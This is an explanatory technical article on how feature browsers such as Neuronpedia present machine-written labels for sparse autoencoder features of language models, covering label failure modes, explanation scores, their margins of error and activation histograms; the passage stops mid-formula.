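# How feature browsers can show label uncertainty and raw evidence

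## Feature labels and the pages that show them

A feature browser is a website or tool for searching and inspecting the internal features of a language model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each feature is inactive on most inputs. The browser gives every feature its own page, with a label near the top. The label is a short phrase, such as "cities" or "dashboard", for what the feature responds to, and another language model usually writes it.

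Many labels are too broad, too narrow or wrong, and readers can't tell this from the label alone. Researchers still search by labels and base further claims on them. A feature page can show other information beside the label, such as a score for how well the label predicts the feature's behaviour, texts that activate the feature, or a second label from a different model. How much this information helps depends on what a label is and how it was produced.

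### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a neural network are often poor units to inspect because they tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network meant to recover those combinations. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

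Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a large open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. An encoder and a decoder make up each one:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector for one token at one place in the network, with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder adds the features up again. Column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ equals $b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training minimises

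$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the features that are not zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra active feature.

The function $\sigma$ determines which features stay at zero. Gemma Scope uses a JumpReLU, which sets the activation $f_i$ to $z_i$ if $z_i$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and to zero otherwise, where $z = W_{enc}x + b_{enc}$. A feature fires on a token when $f_i$ is above zero, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it fires. Since $x$ carries information about both the token and the preceding text, a feature may fire on a word in one sentence but not on the same word in another. In one dictionary from Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

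The training loss does not refer to words or concepts, so training produces numbered directions without names. The Gemma Scope dictionaries range from about 16,400 to about a million features each. Lieberum and colleagues counted more than 30 million features in the main release, though they expected many to overlap. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to name the features of a single dictionary with 131,072 entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which presents an open-source labelling pipeline, also treats labelling by hand as infeasible at this scale.

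### How a machine writes a label

The pipeline begins with a corpus. For one SAE on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction-tuned, nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the public feature browser Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. These roughly 3.1 million tokens come from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, without its copyrighted parts. The language model processes the corpus, the SAE's encoder computes the activation of every feature on every token, and a program saves the tokens where each feature fires most strongly, with the surrounding text. The program then sends these excerpts to an explainer model with a prompt to describe the pattern they share, and stores the response as the label, along with the names of the method and the explainer.

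Methods differ in what they give the explainer. The method that Neuronpedia lists as np_acts-logits-general supplies 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, the token with the strongest activation, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. The pipeline of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* supplies 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, drawn from different ranges of activation strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the 40 strongest excerpts instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the range. An explainer that receives only the strongest activations has no information about the weak ones, which limits the label it can write.

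In all four set-ups, the explainer receives texts on which the feature fires but, apart from neighbouring tokens in the same excerpts, no examples where it does not fire. A phrase that fits every excerpt may therefore also fit many texts on which the feature does not fire. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling, argues that activating examples in general help a user see a pattern but do not test whether an explanation is specific to it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object to any reliance on outside observation because they think it produces superficial explanations. They instead trained a language model to produce the explanation from the feature's decoder direction, without any excerpts.

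Checking a label costs more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports costs of about $5 to generate explanations for 540 features and $45 to score them. At those rates, a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost roughly $1,200 to label and $10,900 to score. The cost of scoring is probably one reason labels on Neuronpedia can carry the note "No Scores".

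The stored phrase may not be a description. One recent label from np_acts-logits-general on Neuronpedia consists of several hundred words of the explainer's working notes, with the task instructions repeated in the middle. Another reads "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira". A reader can guess the pattern (words that begin with "Shak"), but the explainer did not state it. Readers can at least see that these labels are faulty, whereas a fluent but false label looks the same as a correct one.

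### One feature page, item by item

Feature 20156 in the layer 9 dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT is a reasonably typical example. The dictionary holds 131,072 features, and about 121 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, fire on an average token. The feature's page has the following parts.

| Item | Content for feature 20156 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First label | "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" (method oai_token-act-pair, explainer gpt-4o-mini) | Interpretation |
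| Second label | "dashboard" (method np_acts-logits-general, explainer gemini-2.5-flash-lite) | Interpretation |
| Top positive logits | "Dashboard" 2.17, "dashboard" 2.08, "dashboards" 1.60, "DASH" 1.23, "Dash" 1.20 and spelling variants | Evidence, computed from the model's weights |
| Top negative logits | "wymien" −0.36, "Jews" −0.35, "EconPapers" −0.35, "wine" −0.32 and others | Evidence, computed from the model's weights |
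| Activation density | 0.003% of tokens | Evidence, measured on a corpus |
| Example texts | Excerpts with the activation value of the firing token | Evidence, but a selection |
| Test box and steering | Fields for running the model on new text, or with the feature turned up | Evidence that the user produces |
| Configuration | Corpus, number and length of prompts, layer, type of SAE | Conditions under which the evidence holds |

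The two labels lead to different predictions. If a driver writes that a warning light came on in the dashboard, only the second label fits, because the sentence contains no code or interface. Both labels came from small, inexpensive models that used different methods. Neuronpedia traces the token-activation-pair method to OpenAI's paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

The logits give no basis for choosing between them. A logit is the score the model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the numbers on the page estimate how much the feature raises or lowers each score. EleutherAI, a research group, computes them by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into logits. All ten of the top tokens are forms of "dash" or "dashboard", which is good evidence that the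 feature concerns the word but no evidence about the contexts in which it fires. The estimate is also rough because the feature is at layer 9, and the calculation leaves out whatever the remaining 32 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers do with it. The negative logits are much weaker and have no evident theme. Bricken and colleagues suspected that similarly small weights in their own model were interference from other features sharing the same space, so the presence of "wine" among the negative logits may not be meaningful.

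If the density of 0.003% refers to the 3.1 million tokens in the configuration, the feature fired on roughly a hundred of them, and those are the only evidence about it in the corpus. The corpus also varies from page to page. For a feature of Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia lists 10,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, which is less than half as much text and a very different kind.

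Example texts often show more about a feature than its labels do. On another page, Neuronpedia gives a feature the labels "general concepts" and "phrases that refer to general statements or observations about various topics". The feature's three strongest examples all contain the phrase "in general", with activations between 54.31 and 54.42 on the word "general". The top positive logits include "relativity", "izations", "anesthesia" and "aviation", which can all continue the word "general", as in "general relativity" and "generalizations". The examples and logits suggest that the feature tracks the word "general" and what may follow it. Neither label identifies the word itself as the trigger, and a text about general concepts that never uses it might not activate the feature. Three examples are too few to establish what the feature tracks, but they are enough to cast doubt on the labels.

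The evidence on a feature page depends on human choices about the corpus, the length of the excerpts and the rule for selecting examples. Another person using the same model, SAE and settings would still get the same numbers, but a second explainer may well write a different label, as the "dashboard" page illustrates.

### From Anthropic's dashboards to the present site

The layout dates from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published an interactive interface with their paper. For every feature in 90 dictionaries, it showed texts that activate the feature, the feature's effect on the logits, and how setting the feature to zero changed the model's predictions. A second view showed all the features active on each token of a given text. The open-source library *sae-vis* reproduced both views, so anyone with an SAE could make such pages.

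Neuronpedia started a few months before Anthropic's interface. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), its founder Johnny Lin writes that he created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It then became a game whose players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and turned to serving researchers. Neuronpedia's older guide, *SAE Features*, describes Anthropic-style dashboards with machine-written labels. Users could add votes, comments and their own explanations, and some explanations had a score out of 100.

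By March 2025, Lin had counted more than 60 million features and similar objects from 11 models, and more than 50 million explanations. The number of explanations doesn't establish that most features have a description, let alone a reviewed one. For example, the Neuronpedia page for one Gemma-2-9B feature showed "No Explanations Found" in place of a label. The site has since expanded well beyond SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists tools for attention heads, for circuit graphs (diagrams of the features that lead to an output) and for translating activations directly into English. According to Neuronpedia, its main search still finds features either by comparing a query with the text of the explanations or by running the user's own text through a model, and only the first method depends on the labels being right.

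### Three ways a label fails

Two quantities describe how well a label fits. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the feature fires and $L$ the set of inputs that the label fits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}$$

A label's recall is the share of the feature's firings that the label covers, and its precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the feature fires. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature fires, so the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Precision is lower than a reader would expect from the label, because the feature doesn't fire on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix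 "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead.

A label that is too broad has high recall and low precision. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns of an illusion of interpretability in this case, because a broad phrase seems to suit every example on the page, and notes that precision takes more work to measure than recall. A feature's density gives a quick upper bound on precision, which can never exceed $|F|/|L|$, the density divided by the share of text that the label fits. For example, one feature of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "structures and patterns in data" on Neuronpedia and a density of 0.199%. If that phrase fitted even 2% of tokens, its precision would be at most 10%.

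A label can also be too narrow, so that the feature fires where the label fits but also in many cases the label misses. Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may be too narrow in this way. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the practice to naming water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate for extreme cases but misleading about ordinary ones.

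A label can also describe the wrong property. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature that an explainer labeled "citation numbers", which described the text around the activations. In every excerpt, the token right after the strongest activation was "8", and a method that shows the explainer those following tokens produced the label "say 8" instead. A label for the wrong property may score well on recall and precision as long as the two properties occur together in the corpus, but fail on text where they don't.

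Label error propagation occurs when a wrong label carries over into search results, circuit graphs, later analyses and published claims. For example, a researcher searching for features about citations might find the one wrongly labelled "citation numbers" and count it as part of how the model handles references. The mistake then becomes part of a finding about the model, and readers would have to go back to the excerpts to discover it. Search lists and graph nodes make this more likely because they have room for little more than a short phrase.

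## Explanation scores and their margin of error

An explanation score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activations on held-out text, which the explainer did not use to write the label. Usually, a judge model uses the label to predict where the feature fires, and a program compares these predictions with the real activations. Scoring methods differ in what the judge has to predict, so one label can have several quite different scores.

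In an example from EleutherAI, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A useful score would be lower for both than for the correct label.

### Four ways to compute a score

Simulation is the oldest method and comes from OpenAI's work on labelling neurons. The judge receives the label and an excerpt, and predicts for each token $t$ how strongly the feature fires. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

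$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A perfect linear match between predicted and actual activations scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample of the excerpts with the strongest activations and some random ones. This sampling favours broad labels. For example, given the label "the word 'stop'", the judge predicts an activation on every "stop". Those predictions are mostly right in the strongest excerpts, and a few random excerpts are unlikely to contain the word at all.

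Detection asks an easier question. The judge receives the label and a handful of excerpts (five at a time in EleutherAI's tests) and answers yes or no for each one: does the feature fire anywhere in this text? Some of the excerpts come from the feature's activations and the others are random texts on which it is silent. The score averages two success rates:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

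$P$ is the number of excerpts on which the feature fires, and $TP$ is the number of those that the judge identifies. $N$ is the number of silent excerpts, and $TN$ is the number of those that the judge correctly identifies as silent. $TP/P$ is the true positive rate, which is the recall of the label as this judge applies it, and $TN/N$ is the true negative rate. The average of the two rates is the balanced accuracy. A judge that guesses at random, or answers yes to everything, gets 0.5. The judge doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires, so a label can do well in detection by describing the general topic of the texts, even if it is wrong about what triggers the feature.

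Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The program puts delimiters around certain tokens in each excerpt, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Fuzzing scores use the same formula as detection scores. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score high on fuzzing and comparatively low on detection, so comparing the two scores can help identify such labels.

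Fuzzing has at least two versions, which build their incorrect examples differently. EleutherAI's early version took texts on which the feature fires and marked the wrong tokens in some of them, so only the marking was wrong, not the subject of the text. EleutherAI found that its judge failed almost completely on these mismarked texts and suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia's version, described on the site's fuzzing score page, *eleuther_fuzz*, takes texts on which the feature does not fire and marks random tokens in the same proportion as in the firing texts. A judge can often reject these texts because their subject is wrong, without considering the marked tokens. A higher score under Neuronpedia's version may therefore come from easier incorrect examples and not from a better label.

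Embedding scores need no judge. A small encoder network turns the label and each excerpt into vectors, and the program ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the label, much as a search engine ranks documents for a query. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random firing excerpt ranks above a random silent one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{firing}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{silent}} \left(\mathbf{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[q_i = q_j]\right)$$

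Here $q_i$ is the similarity between the label and excerpt $i$. A random ranking gives 0.5.

The choice between these methods depends largely on cost. With 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B as judge, the paper's estimates for 100,000 features are $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $18,700 if the judge goes token by token and $3,600 if it handles all tokens of an excerpt in one pass. The single pass requires log-probabilities that providers of the best closed models do not release. Embedding scores cost about $50.

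The same paper compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 texts, using a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. With only 81 labels, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so the order of the top three is uncertain, although embedding is clearly behind. A label's rating on a given text doesn't fall if the label also fits thousands of other texts, so agreement with these ratings is better evidence about recall than about precision.

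Scores also depend on which model judges the labels. In the same experiments, smaller judges gave the same labels lower fuzzing and detection scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B on average, but the two models' fuzzing and detection scores had similar distributions. A difference between scores from two judges may therefore be due entirely to the judges.

### Reading a score of 0.80

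Neuronpedia's fuzzing method samples 100 contexts (short excerpts) where the feature fires, 10 from each of 10 quantiles of activation strength, and 100 where it doesn't. If the judge accepts 70 of the contexts where the feature fires and rejects 90 of the others, the true positive rate is 0.7, the true negative rate is 0.9, and the score is 0.80.

The first thing missing from this number is its margin of error. If the contexts are independent draws, the standard error of the score is

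$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.027$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±0.05. A true value anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85 would be compatible with the result. For two labels tested on separate samples, the interval around the difference is wider, about ±0.08, so a browser that ranks a label with 0.83 above one with 0.80 is mostly ranking noise. Testing both labels on the same contexts would narrow the interval. Splitting the score by activation strength makes it much wider, because each quantile contains only ten contexts and a rate of 0.7 from ten contexts has a margin of almost ±0.3.

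Even ±0.05 is somewhat optimistic. It leaves out the judge's randomness. Neuronpedia runs the judge at a temperature of 0.7, so it can answer the same question differently on two runs. The figure also assumes that there are enough contexts the explainer hasn't already seen. The "dashboard" feature described earlier fired on roughly a hundred tokens in its whole corpus, so a test with 100 firing contexts would have to reuse the excerpts the explainer used to write the label. Features that fire this rarely are common in large dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired no more than 200 times on a 10-million-token sample of web text, and half of those never fired at all. On text closer to the SAE's training data, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired.

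The second thing missing is the precision of the label in ordinary text. Half the contexts in the test are firing contexts, but in a real corpus they are rare. If $\gamma$ is the share of contexts in which the feature fires, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\gamma \cdot TPR}{\gamma \cdot TPR + (1-\gamma)(1-TNR)}$$

where $TPR$ and $TNR$ are the true positive and true negative rates. Take a feature that fires in 1 context in 1,000. This is about right for the "dashboard" feature, whose density of 0.003% of tokens works out to one firing in every thousand contexts of 32 tokens. Out of a million contexts, 1,000 contain a firing and the judge accepts 700 of them. Of the 999,000 silent contexts it wrongly accepts a tenth, or 99,900. Only 700 of the 100,600 accepted contexts are correct, so the precision is about 0.7%. In the balanced test, the same answers look like a precision of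 87.5%, because 70 of the 80 accepted contexts are correct.

The score can't be converted into a precision without the true positive and true negative rates. Rates of 0.61 and 0.99, respectively, also average to 0.80 but give a precision of about 6%, while rates of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.3%. All three labels would have the same score, but this twentyfold difference in precision would matter a lot to a reader who wants to use the label to find texts that activate the feature.

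Even if the judge rejects all 100 silent contexts, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Precision at the feature's natural frequency would then be about 3%. One hundred silent contexts are too few to measure the errors that matter at this frequency.

Some of the false acceptances may also come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of the contexts where the feature is silent, regardless of the label, measured precision for this feature could not exceed about 9%, even with a perfect label. Measured precision depends on both the label and the judge, so a low figure is a reason to check the accepted contexts before concluding that the label is wrong.

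### Metrics that miss a broad label

The weakness is partly in the formulas. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses 19 published evaluation methods in one notation and tests 18 metrics with two simple checks. In this notation, a label is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every input the label fits, and a feature or neuron is a list of its activations. A metric compares the two lists.

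The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test randomly adds positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both tests. A fall counts only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The tests covered units from vision and language models, and simulated units whose activations match a concept perfectly.

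| Metric | Where explanation scores use it | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ratings of firing examples only | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection, fuzzing | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | Embedding | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Simulation as usually run | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | Tests on generated text | 45.7% | 99.8% |
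| Correlation, uniform sample | Simulation without oversampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1-score | Some studies of neurons | 93.7% | 99.8% |

The percentages are averages for real units. Five metrics passed: the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), correlation on a uniform sample, intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics rather than Neuronpedia's software, but the formulas correspond. Detection, fuzzing, embedding scores and the usual form of simulation all use formulas whose results do not reliably fall when a label becomes too broad.

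Balanced accuracy shows why. Take a feature that fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and a label that fits all of these plus an equal number of others. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. The true positive rate is also 1, while the true negative rate drops only to $1 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the extra inputs are a tiny part of all the silent ones. The score falls by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

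The score would fall by 0.5 for $\gamma = 0.5$, but by only 0.0005 for a feature that fires on 1 input in 1,000. That is about a hundredth of the score's margin of error, even though the precision has halved. In a test with 100 silent contexts, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of the extra inputs. The F1-score would fall by a third in the same situation, whatever the feature's frequency.

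Random additions broaden a label artificially, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 units of an image classifier with real superclasses, such as the label "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs. They call the results essentially identical, which slightly overstates the similarity for balanced accuracy. That score fell for 65% of units with real superclasses and for none with random additions, though it still failed the test by a wide margin.

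The paper also tests how well each metric separates right from wrong labels for units whose function is already known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on a uniform sample scored 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on a top-and-random sample 0.66. Most of these units were in the final layer of a classifier, and features inside a language model may behave differently. The argument about rare features can be applied to language models more safely because it is arithmetic and holds for any kind of unit. The paper stresses that passing both checks is only a minimum requirement.

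Replacing balanced accuracy with the F1-score on the same 200 contexts would not help much. The feature fires in half of them, so the F1-score would use the inflated precision of 87.5% instead of the 0.7%. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a test can oversample firing inputs if it then corrects for the sampling, as the precision formula above does. The correction needs an accurate false-acceptance rate, which takes many more silent contexts to estimate. If a label produces no errors on about 3,000 silent contexts, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A label with near-perfect recall would then have a precision of at least 50% for a feature that fires in 1 of every 1,000 contexts. At the detection price given above, testing 3,000 contexts would cost about 18 cents per feature, or $23,000 for a dictionary of 131,072 features. Testing on silent contexts that closely resemble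 the firing ones is a cheaper way to find a broad label's mistakes.

### Scores on random models and partly random SAEs

Researchers also average explanation scores over many features to judge whether an SAE has found something real in a model. Two groups tested this method against random baselines, one by randomising the language model and the other by randomising parts of the SAE.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and three random versions: the model before training, one with all weights replaced by random numbers of similar scale, and one that kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and randomised the rest. They sampled 100 features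 per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge the labels, and computed an AUROC from the fuzzing answers.

For the largest model, the score curves for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the random networks scored further below the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the embedding of each token occurrence with fresh random noise. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the test does give low scores when a feature has no pattern to describe.

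Random networks have patterns because the same token always enters as the same vector, and random layers seem to preserve some of that structure. One feature from an untrained network was active on "papers" in all three of its strongest examples, and its label began with that word. Another responded to "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, activation tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained networks it spread out in later layers. Some features of trained networks had both a wide spread and a high score, which suggests that they were more abstract and had accurate labels. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a feature for one word and a feature for an idea can both get 0.9.

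In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In the best-known comparison, each decoder direction started as a random vector and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that vector throughout training. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The test used 200 features per SAE from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the strongest excerpts, and a separate instance judged 50 texts on which the feature fired and 50 on which it didn't.

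The two numbers are close, but training may still have made a difference. Both come from a single run. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a guess, the interval around the difference would be about ±0.02 and the fully trained SAE would be slightly ahead. The word "random" also overstates how restricted the directions were. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, which leaves considerable room to learn.

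It matters more for labels that the encoder in this version trained freely, because the encoder determines where a feature fires, which is all the score tests. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Randomizing the encoder therefore did affect the score, and the near-match between 0.87 and 0.90 mainly concerns SAEs with learned firing patterns and restricted output directions.

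Neither study shows that high-scoring labels are false. Explanation scores test whether a label predicts activations, and the label for the "papers" feature may do so accurately even though the network is random and has learned nothing. But the baselines do undermine using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has recovered concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models capture nothing extra, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

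The defence works for a single label only to the extent that the test is hard. When the silent texts are random, a label with roughly the right word or subject may score highly, in a trained network or a random one. The baselines don't show whether a score of 0.87 reflects simple features with accurate labels or complicated features with labels just good enough for an easy test. A low score is also ambiguous. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature that promotes words about reputation in the output but has no simple pattern in its input. Its detection score was 0.6, but a test of its effects suits it better.

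### What to print beside the number

The simplest random baseline for a label is a label borrowed from another feature, tested on the same contexts with the same judge. EleutherAI plotted scores for such random explanations next to the real ones. If the real label scores 0.8 and the borrowed one 0.5, the real label carries information about this feature. If the borrowed label scores 0.7, most of the real label's apparent success comes from the test. A claim about the whole SAE needs a different baseline, the average score from a randomised model or SAE.

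For the worked example, a complete entry on a feature page could look like this. The baseline value is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Fuzzing |
| Judge | Name and version of the model, temperature 0.7 |
| Sample | 100 firing contexts, 10 from each quantile of strength, and 100 silent contexts; none used to write the label |
| Negatives | Random silent texts with random tokens marked |
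| Score | 0.80 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.85) |
| Recall | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) |
| Precision in ordinary text | About 0.7% (0.4% to 1.3%) if the feature fires in 1 context in 1,000 |
| Same test with another feature's label | 0.52 |

The precision range covers only the uncertainty in the false-acceptance rate, with recall held at 0.70. A browser could reasonably show the score, recall and precision on the page and put the rest one click away, as long as it shows the method and judge wherever it sorts or compares labels by score.

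Most of this costs nothing extra. The program that computes the score already has the four counts, and the frequency of firing contexts comes from the stored activations. Only the borrowed label needs new answers from the judge. For fuzzing with 200 contexts per feature, these would add about $1,350 per 100,000 features, based on the prices above for 100 excerpts per feature. A browser could estimate a typical baseline for much less by using only a sample of features.

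## Activation histograms and examples from every strength range

Two labels with the same explanation score can fail at different activation strengths. One may fit all of a feature's strong activations but few of its weak ones, while the other misses some at every strength. An activation histogram shows how often a feature fires at each strength, and example texts from several parts of the histogram let a reader check at which strengths the label fits.

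### How a browser computes the histogram and the density

The browser runs its corpus through the language model and the SAE, and records the feature's activation $f(t)$ on every token $t$. With $T$ tokens in the corpus, the activation density is

$$\text{density} = \frac{|\{t : f(t) > 0\}|}{T}$$

To make the histogram, the program usually drops the zero activations, divides the range from zero to the largest activation into bins of equal width, and counts the tokens in each bin. If it kept the zeros, their bar would be so tall that the others would be hard to see. The "dashboard" feature's activation, for example, is zero on 99.997% of tokens.

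The corpus limits what either display can show. The table shows how many firings to expect in the 3.1 million tokens (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each) that Neuronpedia lists on that feature's page.

| Density | Expected firings | Likely range (95%) | Firings in each tenth of the strength ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,146 | 3,036 to 3,256 | 315 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 280 to 349 | 31 |
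| 0.003% ("dashboard") | 94 | 75 to 113 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 21 to 43 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 0 to 7 | Fewer than 1 |

A feature with a density of one in a million has a 4% chance of not firing at all in this corpus. The ranges assume that firings are independent, which is optimistic because a single article about car dashboards could supply a dozen of the 94 firings.

Prompt length also affects how often a feature fires. The same page lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the SAE, eight times the length of the browser's prompts, so a feature that depends on a long stretch of text may fire less often in the browser than in normal use. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the share of features that never fired on web text fell from 15% to 5% when the passages were 1,024 tokens long instead of 256. Truncating the examples can cause a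 similar problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that some published example texts no longer activated their features, probably because of truncation, and excluded every feature for which fewer than 90% of the texts still activated it.

Density is also a clue to whether a feature is worth labelling. Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of all features in a dictionary on a logarithmic scale and often found two clusters. In one dictionary, they lay around $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. They reported informally that almost all features in the higher-density cluster were interpretable and almost none in the lower-density cluster were. The lower-density cluster seemed to be an artefact of SAE training. Neuronpedia's corpus is too small to tell the clusters apart reliably, since a feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ would fire an average of 0.3 times in it. A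 page with one or two examples could therefore belong to a rare but genuine feature or to an artefact.

### Reading tails and humps

A histogram with a long tail has many weak activations and a few very strong ones. This shape is compatible with a single concept that is present to different degrees. It is equally compatible with several concepts, only one of which produces strong activations. To tell these apart, Bricken and colleagues coloured each bar by how well the tokens in it fitted the label. For the Arabic-script feature, they computed

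$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

for the text $s$ around each token, which measures how much more likely the text is in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole. In the coloured histogram, the bars are almost entirely Arabic above an activation of about 5 and mostly other text at the weak end. Most labels have no such formula, but a browser could colour the bars with a judge model's answers instead.

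A histogram with two humps suggests that the feature fires on two kinds of input. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing texts that activate chosen features, included five such features because earlier work had described them as particularly high quality. A plausible reason is that the gap between the humps separates clear detections from weak background activation, so the feature works almost like a switch. But a feature that responds to unrelated concepts at different strengths would produce the same shape, and readers need examples from both humps to tell the two cases apart.

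A histogram of a small sample can show false humps. If the program spreads the 94 firings of the "dashboard" feature over 20 bins, the average bin has fewer than five. A bin with an expected count of five will contain two or fewer about one time in eight, so a dip in the middle of this histogram would be weak evidence of two real humps. Wider bins reduce the noise but can merge humps that are real.

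A logarithmic axis can create a hump by itself. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of activation strengths $x$, the distribution of $\ln x$ is $x\,p(x)$. An exponential distribution with mean $\mu$,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}e^{-x/\mu}$$

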